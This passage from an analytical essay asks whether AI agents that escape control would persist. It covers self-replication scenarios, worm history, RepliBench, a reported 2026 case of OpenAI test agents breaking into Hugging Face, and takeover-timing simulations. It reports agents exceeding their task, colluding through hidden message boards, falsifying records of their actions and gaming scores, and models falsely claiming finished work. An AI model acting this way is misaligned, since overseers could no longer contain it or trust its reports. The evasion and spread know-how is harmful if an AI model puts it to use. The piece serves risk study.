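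R also doesn't measure how fast a system spreads. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that a small AI model spreading over household devices might take days to double its numbers. At three days per doubling, it would take about two months to grow from one installation to a million. That is slow for malicious software, but it would give governments little time to agree on a response, and there would be no central machine to switch off.

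### Spam, a power grid and a chemical plant

Which of the four premises hold, and why, depends on the case. An agent might keep sending advertising emails for a company that went bankrupt years ago, because somebody prepaid its bills and nobody remembers the password. It has escaped control and it lasts, but if it wastes $200 of other people's time a day, the total after ten years is $730,000. It survives because it does so little harm that nobody will spend $50,000 to find it. A hundred thousand such agents would waste $20 million of people's time a day, and someone would then pay to find them.

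Suppose the controller that balances supply and demand on a national power grid has a fault that causes local blackouts costing $2 million a day. The engineers know about the fault and could switch the controller off immediately. But the grid has grown too complicated to run by hand without rationing, which would cost $50 million a day, and a replacement will take 300 days to build and test. The engineers keep the faulty controller running until the replacement is ready, because that costs $600 million and switching it off would cost $15 billion.

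This controller lasts because people depend on it, not because it has copied itself, hidden or broken through any security. The company installed it on purpose, so the argument doesn't require an estimate of the chance of an escape. People have already noticed the problem and left the system running, so the objection that they would notice and shut it down doesn't apply. Dependence is also a more natural way for a mundane failure to last, because a bug doesn't make a program able to hide, and most companies already run useful programs with bugs in them.

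Sensible operators will accept harm from a system they depend on only up to a limit. These engineers would switch the controller off if its faults cost more than $50 million a day. The limit rises as the alternative gets worse. If the staff who knew how to run the grid by hand have retired, switching off the controller may mean having no grid at all, and people will put up with a lot to avoid that. Preparations such as spare equipment, trained staff and an older system kept in working order lower the limit by making the controller less disruptive to remove. Companies tend to cut these preparations, perhaps because they don't make the controller itself more reliable.

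The grid failure would become a catastrophe only if the same fault disabled controllers in many countries at once. The clustering problem therefore applies to faults as well as escapes.

The third case is an agent that copies itself and has access to something dangerous. Suppose a chemical company uses an agent to adjust valves and instructs it to keep the service running at all times. The agent interprets this as a reason to start copies of itself on backup computers. Every copy has the login for the valves, but none takes account of what the others are doing, so their commands conflict. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of causing a poisonous leak, and the copies' mistakes are independent, then 500 copies running for a week have about a 97 per cent chance of causing at least one leak.

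This doesn't require the system to become more capable or to be hostile. A single command is enough to do the damage, so removing the copies within an hour could be too late. But the danger comes from the login, and copying the system can't make harmless access dangerous. All 500 copies use the same login, so the company can make them harmless by cancelling it, even if it never locates them. Limiting access therefore protects people better in this case than hunting for copies.

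Written scenarios of rogue AI also put most of the danger in a small share of the copies. A variant of *AI 2027*, a well-known imagined timeline of AI progress, describes about 100,000 self-copying systems running without human oversight by November 2026. Of these, 70 per cent try to earn money and 3 per cent, or about 3,000, have destructive aims. These numbers are part of a story and prove nothing. Even within the story, the harm those 3,000 systems could do depends on what they can reach.

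### Computer viruses have lasted without causing a catastrophe

Civilisation has survived decades of computer viruses and worms copying themselves across the world's computers, even though some have outlasted every attempt to remove them. An escaped AI agent might likewise be an expensive nuisance that people can live with.

Supporters of the argument reply that an ordinary virus can do only what its programmers wrote it to do, and fixing the weakness it exploits stops it from spreading that way. An AI agent could try another method. Zhou and Freeman argue that an AI replicator, unlike ordinary malicious software, could work out how to use devices it had never encountered.

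Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, is not very impressed by this difference. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* he points out that earlier malicious software already ran on many kinds of device, although a person had to adapt it to each one. He expects AI to take over that work, which would "change the economics between attackers and defenders", but not to do anything new.

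Bailey is probably right about the near future, but easier adaptation could matter a lot even if adaptation itself is nothing new. If adapting to a new type of device takes an hour of computing instead of a week of a criminal's time, a copy can spread to more places before somebody removes it, which raises R. If R is already just below 1, a small rise is enough to push it above 1.

The history of computer viruses is good evidence that a program that only spreads is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It is less relevant to the grid controller because, unlike a virus, the controller runs an electricity supply that people depend on.

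### Somebody has to pay for it

An escaped system can also run out of money, as some of the vending agents did. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 forum essay about AI agents that might spread by copying themselves, argues that an agent needs one of the best models to be at all effective. Such models are expensive to run, and the commenter doubts that crime would earn enough to support a large population of agents.

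METR (2024) began with a similar doubt but changed its mind. It considered fraud in which criminals send emails that appear to come from a manager or business partner and ask for a payment. METR calculated that AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 per cent of that market. It found no decisive barrier to rogue agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

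That calculation estimates what agents could earn if they succeeded, but it leaves out some of the difficulty. The agents would have to take business from experienced criminals and move the money without losing it, and keep doing both while banks and police responded to the new wave of fraud. Agents earning hundreds of millions would also attract far more attention than a single agent stealing enough to pay its own bills.

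A program can avoid paying for its upkeep by running on other people's devices, as in Zhou and Freeman's scenario, but it then has to use a small, less capable model and spread slowly. The cost of upkeep therefore probably won't stop every escaped system, but those that avoid it will be less capable. This disadvantage shrinks as small models improve.

The grid controller has no such trouble, because its owners pay for it.

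### Defenders will have AI too

People looking for escaped systems can also use AI, and will usually have more of it. A company with a data centre can run far more copies of a better model than a program hiding on stolen devices. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Palisade Research, a security laboratory, expects AI agents to eventually dominate both attack and defence. Which side will gain more is an open question.

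Defenders currently have several advantages. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents did significantly worse on challenges that needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent. An escaped system needs those skills to last. Copying a large model is also conspicuous. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy to swinging a ball and chain around a china shop. A program could avoid notice by sending its files slowly, but it would then spread slowly too. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes this trade-off as favouring the defender.

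Defenders also don't need to find every copy. Suppose each copy makes one new copy every two days and survives for three days on average, so R is 1.5. If defenders cut the average survival time to less than two days, R falls below 1 and every line eventually dies out, even though many copies will have replicated before being found.

But R may differ from place to place. Suppose it is 0.5 on well-defended company computers and 1.5 on old household devices that nobody updates, and the program spreads mostly between devices of the same kind. Defenders who measure R on company computers will conclude that they are winning, while the program survives on household devices. The owner of an infected television box may never know it is infected and has little reason to care. Better defensive AI helps only if somebody installs it on those devices. Zhou and Freeman want people to harden their systems,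 but also to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay", as quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

AI used for defense may also have the same blind spots as the escaped system if both are built on the same model. Even excellent detection doesn't help against a system that people already know about but can't do without.

If ordinary defence failed, the remaining options would be drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three for a dangerous AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and a specialised AI tool. The pulse and the shutdown would damage many of the hospitals, banks and power companies that people wanted to protect. This is an extreme example of removal doing too much harm, and governments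 would reasonably hesitate. They might also act late because they lacked information. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

### The copies that remain

Another reply to the objection about defenders is that removing most but not all of the copies leaves the ones that were hardest to remove. If those copies pass on whatever made them hard to remove, the next generation is harder to remove too.

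*Personality Self-Replicators* develops this argument for agents whose distinctive part is a few small text files. Such an agent can use a model that somebody else runs, so it only has to copy those files to replicate. Any change to the files acts as a mutation, and changes that help an agent last or spread become more common, even if nobody designs this and the agents don't aim for it.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies. Defenders hold R to 0.8 for 990 of them, but the other ten have a variation that raises it to 1.2. After ten generations only about 168 copies are left, but 62 of them have the variation. By the 26th generation there are more than 1,000 copies again, almost all with the variation. Someone who tracked only the total would have seen a long decline followed by unexplained growth.

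Removing only some of the copies helps the resistant ones only if the others were competing with them for the same computers or money. The ten resistant copies in the example would have multiplied at the same rate if the defenders had left the other 990 alone. Partial removal also leaves fewer copies in which new mutations can arise, and it prevents harm in the meantime. One commenter under the essay therefore goes too far in concluding that about the worst thing people could do is to make copying harder and then stop before the number reaches zero, as with an unfinished course of antibiotics. The comparison with antibiotics is still a reason to watch what kind of copies remain, as well as how many.

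Selection is also limited because it can only work with variations that occur, and most changes to a working program make it worse. The essay's author expects the underlying model to limit what the agents can become, however long they evolve. Another commenter suggested that a population of evolving agents could lead to an outcome similar to a runaway AI takeoff. The author was less sure and replied that many evolutionary lines go extinct.

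The author doesn't expect these agents to cause a catastrophe. The author considers them unlikely to be an existential threat, and less likely than escaped AI models to be even a truly catastrophic one. In the discussion, the author put the chance that they cause serious harm in 2026 at below 20 per cent, excluding scams that people start themselves. The author prefers to compare them to computer viruses, and hopes that a first encounter with them might serve as practice for something worse.

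Selection need not favour harmful copies either, since causing harm attracts attention. It favours copies that last, which they could do by staying quiet or being useful. One commenter expects most self-copying agents to be ones that people welcome and trade with. Another warns that the harmful ones will come under pressure to look helpful. An agent that did the accounts for thousands of small firms wouldn't have to hide, and if it later turned out to have a serious fault, those firms would be in the same position as the engineers with the grid controller.

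## Whether AI systems can persist outside control: the evidence so far

Programs with no intelligence have outlasted determined efforts to remove them. Their history is the longest record of software persisting against people's wishes, and it gives a baseline for judging AI agents.

### Three programs that spread without AI

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988, intending it to spread quietly. When the worm reached a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that administrators would fake a yes, so he made the worm stay about one time in seven even when the answer was yes. That was far too often, and copies piled up until computers slowed to a halt. Restarting a machine helped only until the next copy arrived.

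Programmers at Berkeley, Purdue and elsewhere developed fixes within about a day, and most sites recovered within a few days. The General Accounting Office, the American government's auditor, estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The usual count of 6,000 infected machines is just as uncertain. Morris's friend Paul Graham recalls that it came from someone guessing that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them.

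The mistake that did the damage also drew attention to the worm. If the worm had copied itself less often, it would have caused little slowdown and might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier for the vulnerability it exploited, but millions of people had not installed it. Estimates of how many computers were infected in 2009 range from a few million to 15 million. Manchester's city council alone reported a cost of about £1.5 million. One rough extrapolation put the worldwide cost as high as $9.1 billion, but nobody has measured the actual figure.

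In February 2009 Microsoft and a group of other companies and researchers began taking over the web addresses from which copies of the Conficker worm collected their instructions. The people behind the worm eventually abandoned it, but in 2015 Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that nearly a million computers were still infected. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference, and infections were declining even more slowly than the use of Windows XP.

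Conficker therefore persisted for years with nobody controlling it, partly because a copy without instructions did so little that the owner of an infected computer had no reason to look for it. The companies had contained the worm without removing it, which was enough because it couldn't find a new source of instructions by itself.

Emotet started in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details, and its owners later sold other criminals access to the computers it had infected. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers and put the damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized its servers, and in April they used those servers to send an update that deleted Emotet. By November it was spreading again. *Personality Self-Replicators* cites this comeback to show how much effort it can take to defend against software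 that spreads.

But criminals had to rebuild the Emotet network, using computers that another gang's program had already infected. Its return is better evidence that criminals persist than that software does. It matters to the second claim because an AI agent might be able to rebuild such a network without any criminals.

### Tests of the ability to replicate

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for whether an AI system could survive independently. *RepliBench* divides this ability into four parts. A system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install a copy on another computer, acquire money or computing power, and keep the copy running without people regaining control.

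The 20 evaluations contain 65 tasks. One of the easier tasks is to create a bitcoin wallet and send a payment. In a much harder one, an agent has to set up a working copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same. AISI ran everything in a closed environment, with imitation payment companies and cloud providers where possible.

The best of the seven models scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. This scoring is generous, because a model passes a task if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 7 per cent chance of success on each will pass slightly more than half of its tasks. Ten attempts may be a fair allowance for an escaped program that can fail unnoticed, but they are too many for one whose first clumsy attempt would set off an alarm.

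The models were good at renting computers through ordinary websites and at handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They all failed the identity check that a bank might require. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to obtain model weights that had realistic protection. AISI expected later models to find the identity check much easier, because image generators had improved since the test.

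AISI designed RepliBench mainly to rule out danger. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but a model that can do each one may still fail to combine them. If a model succeeds at each of four tasks 60 per cent of the time, independently, it will complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts.

The scores may also understate what the models could do. Some models refused to continue after identifying the environment as a simulation, and others skipped steps that looked unethical or claimed to have finished work they had not started. A model can therefore score low because it is unwilling, not just unable, to do a task, and a different version of the same model might be more willing.

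In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate on its self-replication evaluations at 60 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* singles this out as a particularly concerning area of improvement. But AISI cautions that the abilities are improving only in controlled, simplified environments. A simulated cloud company, for example, has no staff to check for fraud or question a sudden rise in a customer's bill. The RepliBench results in the report date from the third quarter of 2025, so they don't cover the models behind the incidents of 2026.

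In 2026, Palisade Research came closer to testing the whole sequence, using agents that broke into other computers and copied themselves there. But the agents ran on large models, and moving a large model is easy to notice.

An agent that depends on somebody else's model has much less to move. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, the files that distinguish one agent from another in OpenClaw, a popular free program for running AI agents, total about 50 kilobytes. Even with its history and to-do lists, such an agent would probably be no more than a millionth of the size of a large model's weights, and copying it would take about a second. But the company running the model can cut the agent off.

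*Persona self-replication experiment*, from April 2026, bears on that weakness. The researchers trained GPT-4o to reliably express an "awakened" AI persona from an online community, then had the persona direct its own transfer to an ordinary copy of GPT-4o. The persona survived there without the instructions that had originally produced it, and the original had difficulty telling the copy from itself. The transfer also worked on Llama-3.3-70B, a very different model that anybody can download.

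In principle, therefore, a persona could survive after a company withdrew the model it started on. But the researchers tested only whether a persona could survive copying. They arranged the transfer and chose the destination themselves, so their results don't show whether an agent could find a computer, pay for it and avoid discovery.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for the public. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped the laboratory. The Hugging Face incident is unusually well documented because Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators all published accounts.

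The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can break into software. An agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that some, usually those with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

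The agents seem to have broken into another company mainly to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the flag for any of their tasks. They didn't submit these flags because they assumed a grader would read their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed without the break-in.

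Agents at OpenAI had been going beyond their limits since May. The table lists the main episodes from the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Episode | Cause | Time uncontrolled | Who noticed | How it ended | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access during training, from 26 May | Training tasks that needed files the agents couldn't reach | Up to 40 days | An OpenAI team, at about the time it began | OpenAI took the shared server offline on 5 July | Use of strangers' exposed logins |
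| Takeover of an internal software server, from 26 June | A hacking test, an unknown security flaw and a login that many agents shared | 9 days | A monitoring tool, on 27 June | The server failed under the load and OpenAI took it offline | An outage |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 8 to 13 July | Impossible tasks and a wrong assumption about scoring | About 5 days, half of them inside Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Many test runs stopped, and Hugging Face cut off access | Stolen logins, private data read and four private code repositories copied |
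| Takeover of further OpenAI systems, 19 July | Another hacking test, and material that earlier agents had left behind | 1 to 2 days | A monitoring tool, the same day | OpenAI stopped the test | Part of OpenAI's research system had to be rebuilt |

In under 13 hours, the agents that broke into Hugging Face went from running code in one place to having administrator access to several groups of the company's computers. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's report that it later recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. These took place over four and a half days, an average of around 160 an hour.

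The harm was small by comparison, and far from serious. According to Schneier, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be related to the tests they were trying to pass. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild computers and replace many passwords and keys.

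But the harm was limited in large part because of what the agents were trying to do. With the same access and a different goal, they could have deleted data or altered the models that other companies download. One agent did change a private copy of Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached the public service.

Most of what is known about the other three episodes comes from OpenAI alone. METR sent two people and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read them, which they describe as often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR puts the official start at 26 June, but nearly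 all the records it read were from 7 July or later. METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report.

### Mundane causes and strategic behaviour

Each episode has mundane causes, such as a missing file, a login that too many agents shared or a task that nobody could complete. The agents' behavior afterward fits the definition of a mundane failure less well, because they acted strategically. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that helped the group.

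METR also found that some agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway. Others worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

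The July attack is probably best described as a mundane failure that turned strategic. The agents acted strategically, but their goal was trivial: they were trying to pass a test. The case is awkward for people who expect only ordinary malfunctions, because 700 agents cooperated in the attack. It is also awkward for those who expect AI to seek power, because the agents put so much effort into a test score.

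The four episodes are also weaker evidence than four independent failures would be. They happened within eight weeks at one company, on connected systems, and OpenAI believes that one experimental model was responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained that model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. Companies that don't train for those qualities should expect less of this behaviour.

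### Noticing the failure and stopping it

On its own systems, OpenAI noticed each problem within about a day but took much longer to recognise how serious it was. When the monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. It ran for another week, until the server failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

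OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, fixed the flaws it had found, and restarted its hacking tests two days later. By the next day, agents had built a new message board. The fixes had not dealt with the agents' behaviour, and the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

OpenAI took even longer to learn about the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts through security alerts, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It had asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen logins and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, a detail Willison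 (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Until then Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. RAND's exercise had treated identifying the attacker as a problem for governments facing a global attack. The July incident suggests it is also a problem in a much smaller case, even when the company responsible is not trying to hide. Schneier points out that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. A week of uncertainty would be dangerous then.

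Hugging Face's experience also qualifies the argument that defenders will have better AI than an escaped system. Its analysis agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI, meanwhile, had reduced the attacking agents' safeguards for the test.

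### What kept running after discovery

The Hugging Face attack ended for at least two reasons. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the last action to 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. But many of the agents' runs had already stopped early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Test runs eventually end, so each agent could operate for only a limited time. The attack might have ended within days even if Hugging Face had done nothing.

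It might also have continued, because OpenAI kept supplying new agents. The company launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and many of the new agents found the message board and joined in. No agent needed to copy itself for this to happen. This resembles Cadotte's model, in which new escapes replace the lines that die out. In a case like this, people have to stop the tests as well as remove the agents that have got out.

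The material the agents left behind lasted longest. On 19 July, agents using a different experimental model found material from the earlier attacks and used it to regain administrator powers over the software server. The earlier agents' work could therefore help later ones even when the earlier agents were no longer running. Something may also have persisted through training. OpenAI notes that the model behind most of the July attack had been in training while agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. That may be why its agents were so quick to build a new message board, although OpenAI hasn't established this.

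Some of the models also ran for days after OpenAI knew about the attack. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and believed on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family, but on 29 July it found another saved version still in light use. It had overlooked this version while urgently trying to switch off its own models on its own computers. OpenAI doesn't report any misconduct by that version during those six days.

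These delays are different from being unable to stop a system. OpenAI staff could end a test once they decided to, because the models ran on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face could only lock the agents out, not switch them off, so from its point of view they were close to a stable uncontrolled system for about two and a half days.

The incidents therefore support some of the second claim's premises better than others. Agents escaped control together and in large numbers, as one would expect if they share a model and a weakness, and they did so without becoming more capable. But they lasted for days or weeks and did modest harm. Conficker lasted for years with no ability to plan, so persistence seems to depend at least as much on where a program runs and whether anyone tries to remove it as on how capable it is.

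Incident reports are also a biased sample. They leave out systems that persist unnoticed and systems that a company discovers but doesn't disclose. The known cases show how long failures last when somebody eventually notices them, and they probably make detection look easier than it is.

### Removing a system that has spread worldwide

OpenAI could end its agents' activity by stopping a test. If an agent had left the company that made it, others would have to stop it. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists several ways to do this for agents made of small text files. The company hosting the agent could shut down its server, the company providing the model could refuse its requests, and financial firms could block its payments. Security researchers might also find flaws in the software that runs it. According to the essay, stopping these agents would probably range from simple to very difficult.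 The hardest to stop would be an agent that uses a freely available model on a network with no central owner.

If all of this failed, the drastic options Vermeer examined would remain. He chose options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would often be better if people knew where the system was.

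A nuclear warhead exploding in space creates a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which could damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that the pulse from one explosion would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Many computers might survive even then, because a metal-sided building with no windows reduces the strength of the pulse tenfold. Nobody can find out how well the method would work without trying it, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

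Shutting down the internet would be hard for a different reason. Its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. More than 1,500 exchange points connect its networks, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. The American government might be able to halt the top level of the system for looking up web addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run it have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the lookup system at all.

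Even a successful internet shutdown would only stop the system from spreading or coordinating. The existing copies would remain on their computers, as Conficker's did, and people would have to find and delete them without using the internet. If people reconnected too soon, the surviving copies could start spreading again.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to work, though still speculative. One kind would copy itself onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up the processing power it needed. Another would find the rogue AI and delete it. Both would have to spread by breaking into computers, so a design mistake could leave people with a second program they couldn't remove. Ideally the first kind would include an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

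The hunting tool presents a harder choice because it has to be capable enough to beat an opponent that adapts, yet stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that restrictions strong enough to ensure control might make it too weak to win. The tool's main advantage would be computing power, since it could run in whole data centres while the rogue AI might be limited to machines it could break into. He thinks this could make up for the restrictions, if more computing power makes such a tool more capable.

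## Whether early failures lead to better precautions

People would be less likely to need such drastic measures if they had already learned from smaller failures to be careful. A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that could lead people to take stronger precautions. If mundane failures are effective warning shots, they are less dangerous overall than their direct harm suggests, because each one makes a catastrophe less likely. But they have to happen in time, and the precautions people take in response also have to work on more capable systems.

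### The most overconfident system acts first

One argument that warnings will come early is statistical. Suppose 1,000 AI systems are secretly planning to take power from humanity, and each needs ten years to prepare. None knows this figure, so each estimates it and acts when the estimated time runs out. The estimates are normally distributed, with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of two.

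About two-thirds of the systems estimate between eight and twelve years, but the date of the first attempt depends only on the lowest estimate. About one estimate in 740 is below four years, which is at least three standard deviations too low. With 1,000 systems, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one estimate is that low. In a simulation of this model, the first attempt most often came at about 3.8 years, from a system that had done less than 40 per cent of the preparation it needed. Such an attempt would probably fail, and people would learn what they were facing.

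With only ten systems, the first attempt in the simulation most often came at about 7.5 years, though a direct calculation gives a figure closer to 7.2. With three systems, the first attempt was quite often well timed. The chance that none of the three acts more than a year too early is about one in three.

As with escapes from control, the mistakes may not be independent, because copies of one model may all settle on nearly the same date. If three companies supply most of the world's AI, the case with three systems could be more realistic than the case with 1,000.

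A second simulation releases the systems one after another over five years. As the systems improve, the preparation they need falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of their estimates falls from three years to one. The early systems have a head start and are the worst at forecasting. Over 10,000 runs, the median time to the first attempt was 1.7 years, and that attempt was typically 7.6 years too early.

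A cautious system could wait until it was nearly certain of success, but in the meantime people might discover its plan or replace it with a newer model. A system that expects to lose its chance soon may act now, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

The simulations are about hostile systems, but a system that isn't hostile can also cause an alarming accident. For example, a military drone might mistake paintball players for enemy soldiers. Such an accident wouldn't require a plan to take power, so it could happen long before any AI was capable of making one.

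### Takeoff and testing could remove the warnings

The early warning disappears if AI improves fast enough. Another version of the simulation spread the releases over 50 years, during which the preparation needed fell from 100 years to one and the standard deviation of the estimates fell from ten years to about five weeks. Even the rashest early systems planned to wait for decades, so later systems overtook them and made a well-timed first attempt. When the earliest systems needed 70 years instead of 100, the first attempt was premature again.

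A rapid takeoff could have the same effect by producing competent systems before the incompetent ones have acted. The usual reply is that weak systems will exist before the takeoff starts, and their failures could persuade people to prevent it. This is possible in the simple growth model, where even at r = 1.2, capability takes more than three months to double for most of the first year. But people would have to act on failures that still looked minor.

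Testing could also remove the early failures that would serve as warnings. Companies test systems before release to avoid embarrassing accidents, and clumsy systems are the easiest to catch. Suppose 900 of 1,000 hostile systems are clumsy and 100 are careful. If tests catch 99 per cent of the clumsy ones and 20 per cent of the careful ones, 9 clumsy systems and 80 careful ones remain. The share of careful systems has risen from 10 to about 90 per cent, so the first visible failure may come from a competent hostile system.

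Tests like these would still be worth running, since they remove 911 hostile systems. Each system they catch is also a warning, but perhaps only to the company, since outsiders may hear about it late or not at all. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. If companies had to report serious failures in testing, other people could learn from the systems that tests remove.

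### People may not recognise a warning

The blogger Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so people can disagree about whether an incident was a warning or a minor bug. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Because Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, people made jokes and songs about them. Microsoft adjusted the chatbot, and the public got used to that kind of behaviour.

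Gwern compares this to the "normalization of deviance" that precedes many industrial accidents. Workers see a fault, nothing bad follows, and they conclude that the fault is safe. After an accident, investigators find a long record of near misses that everybody had learned to ignore. Knight Capital's 97 unread emails were a small example.

This is a good reason not to wait for an event so alarming that everyone agrees about it. Warnings can still be useful, because people can decide in advance what will count as one. A company could commit to stopping a series of tests if an agent enters another organisation's computers, whatever the agent was trying to do. Staff would then find it harder to explain the event away.

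In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they think a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy attack that people could survive. Any warning would therefore have to come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect danger to grow in proportion to capability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

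They also doubt that AI companies can learn enough from a failure. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to particular wires, a leaking coolant line and the pure oxygen in the cabin. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

The Hugging Face attack only partly fits this description. OpenAI traced the shared login, the impossible tasks and the message boards, all of which engineers can fix, but it is much less clear why so many agents were willing to join the attack. An investigation like this can stop the mundane part of a failure from happening again without explaining the more worrying part.

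There is some historical evidence for both sides. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, COVID-19 did not lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many people suspected that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic. But in May 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States. Drivers could see the queues, investigators could identify the cause, and within three weeks the federal government ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks.

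An AI failure could easily lack both advantages. Suppose a faulty medical AI kills intensive-care patients at dozens of hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, and months pass before anybody connects the deaths. By then, many people will have settled on an explanation that has nothing to do with AI.

### The doomed climber

So far the argument has assumed that people should prevent the failures they can and learn from the rest. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that preventing early failures could be more dangerous than allowing them. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. She would break a few bones if she fell without the chalk, but with it she might climb high enough for the fall to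 kill her.

Their AI version has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

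If all four premises are true, people shouldn't provide safety measures for AI. The paper presents this as a puzzle, and readers who find the conclusion repugnant are asked to say which premise is false. The paper doesn't apply the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous over time.

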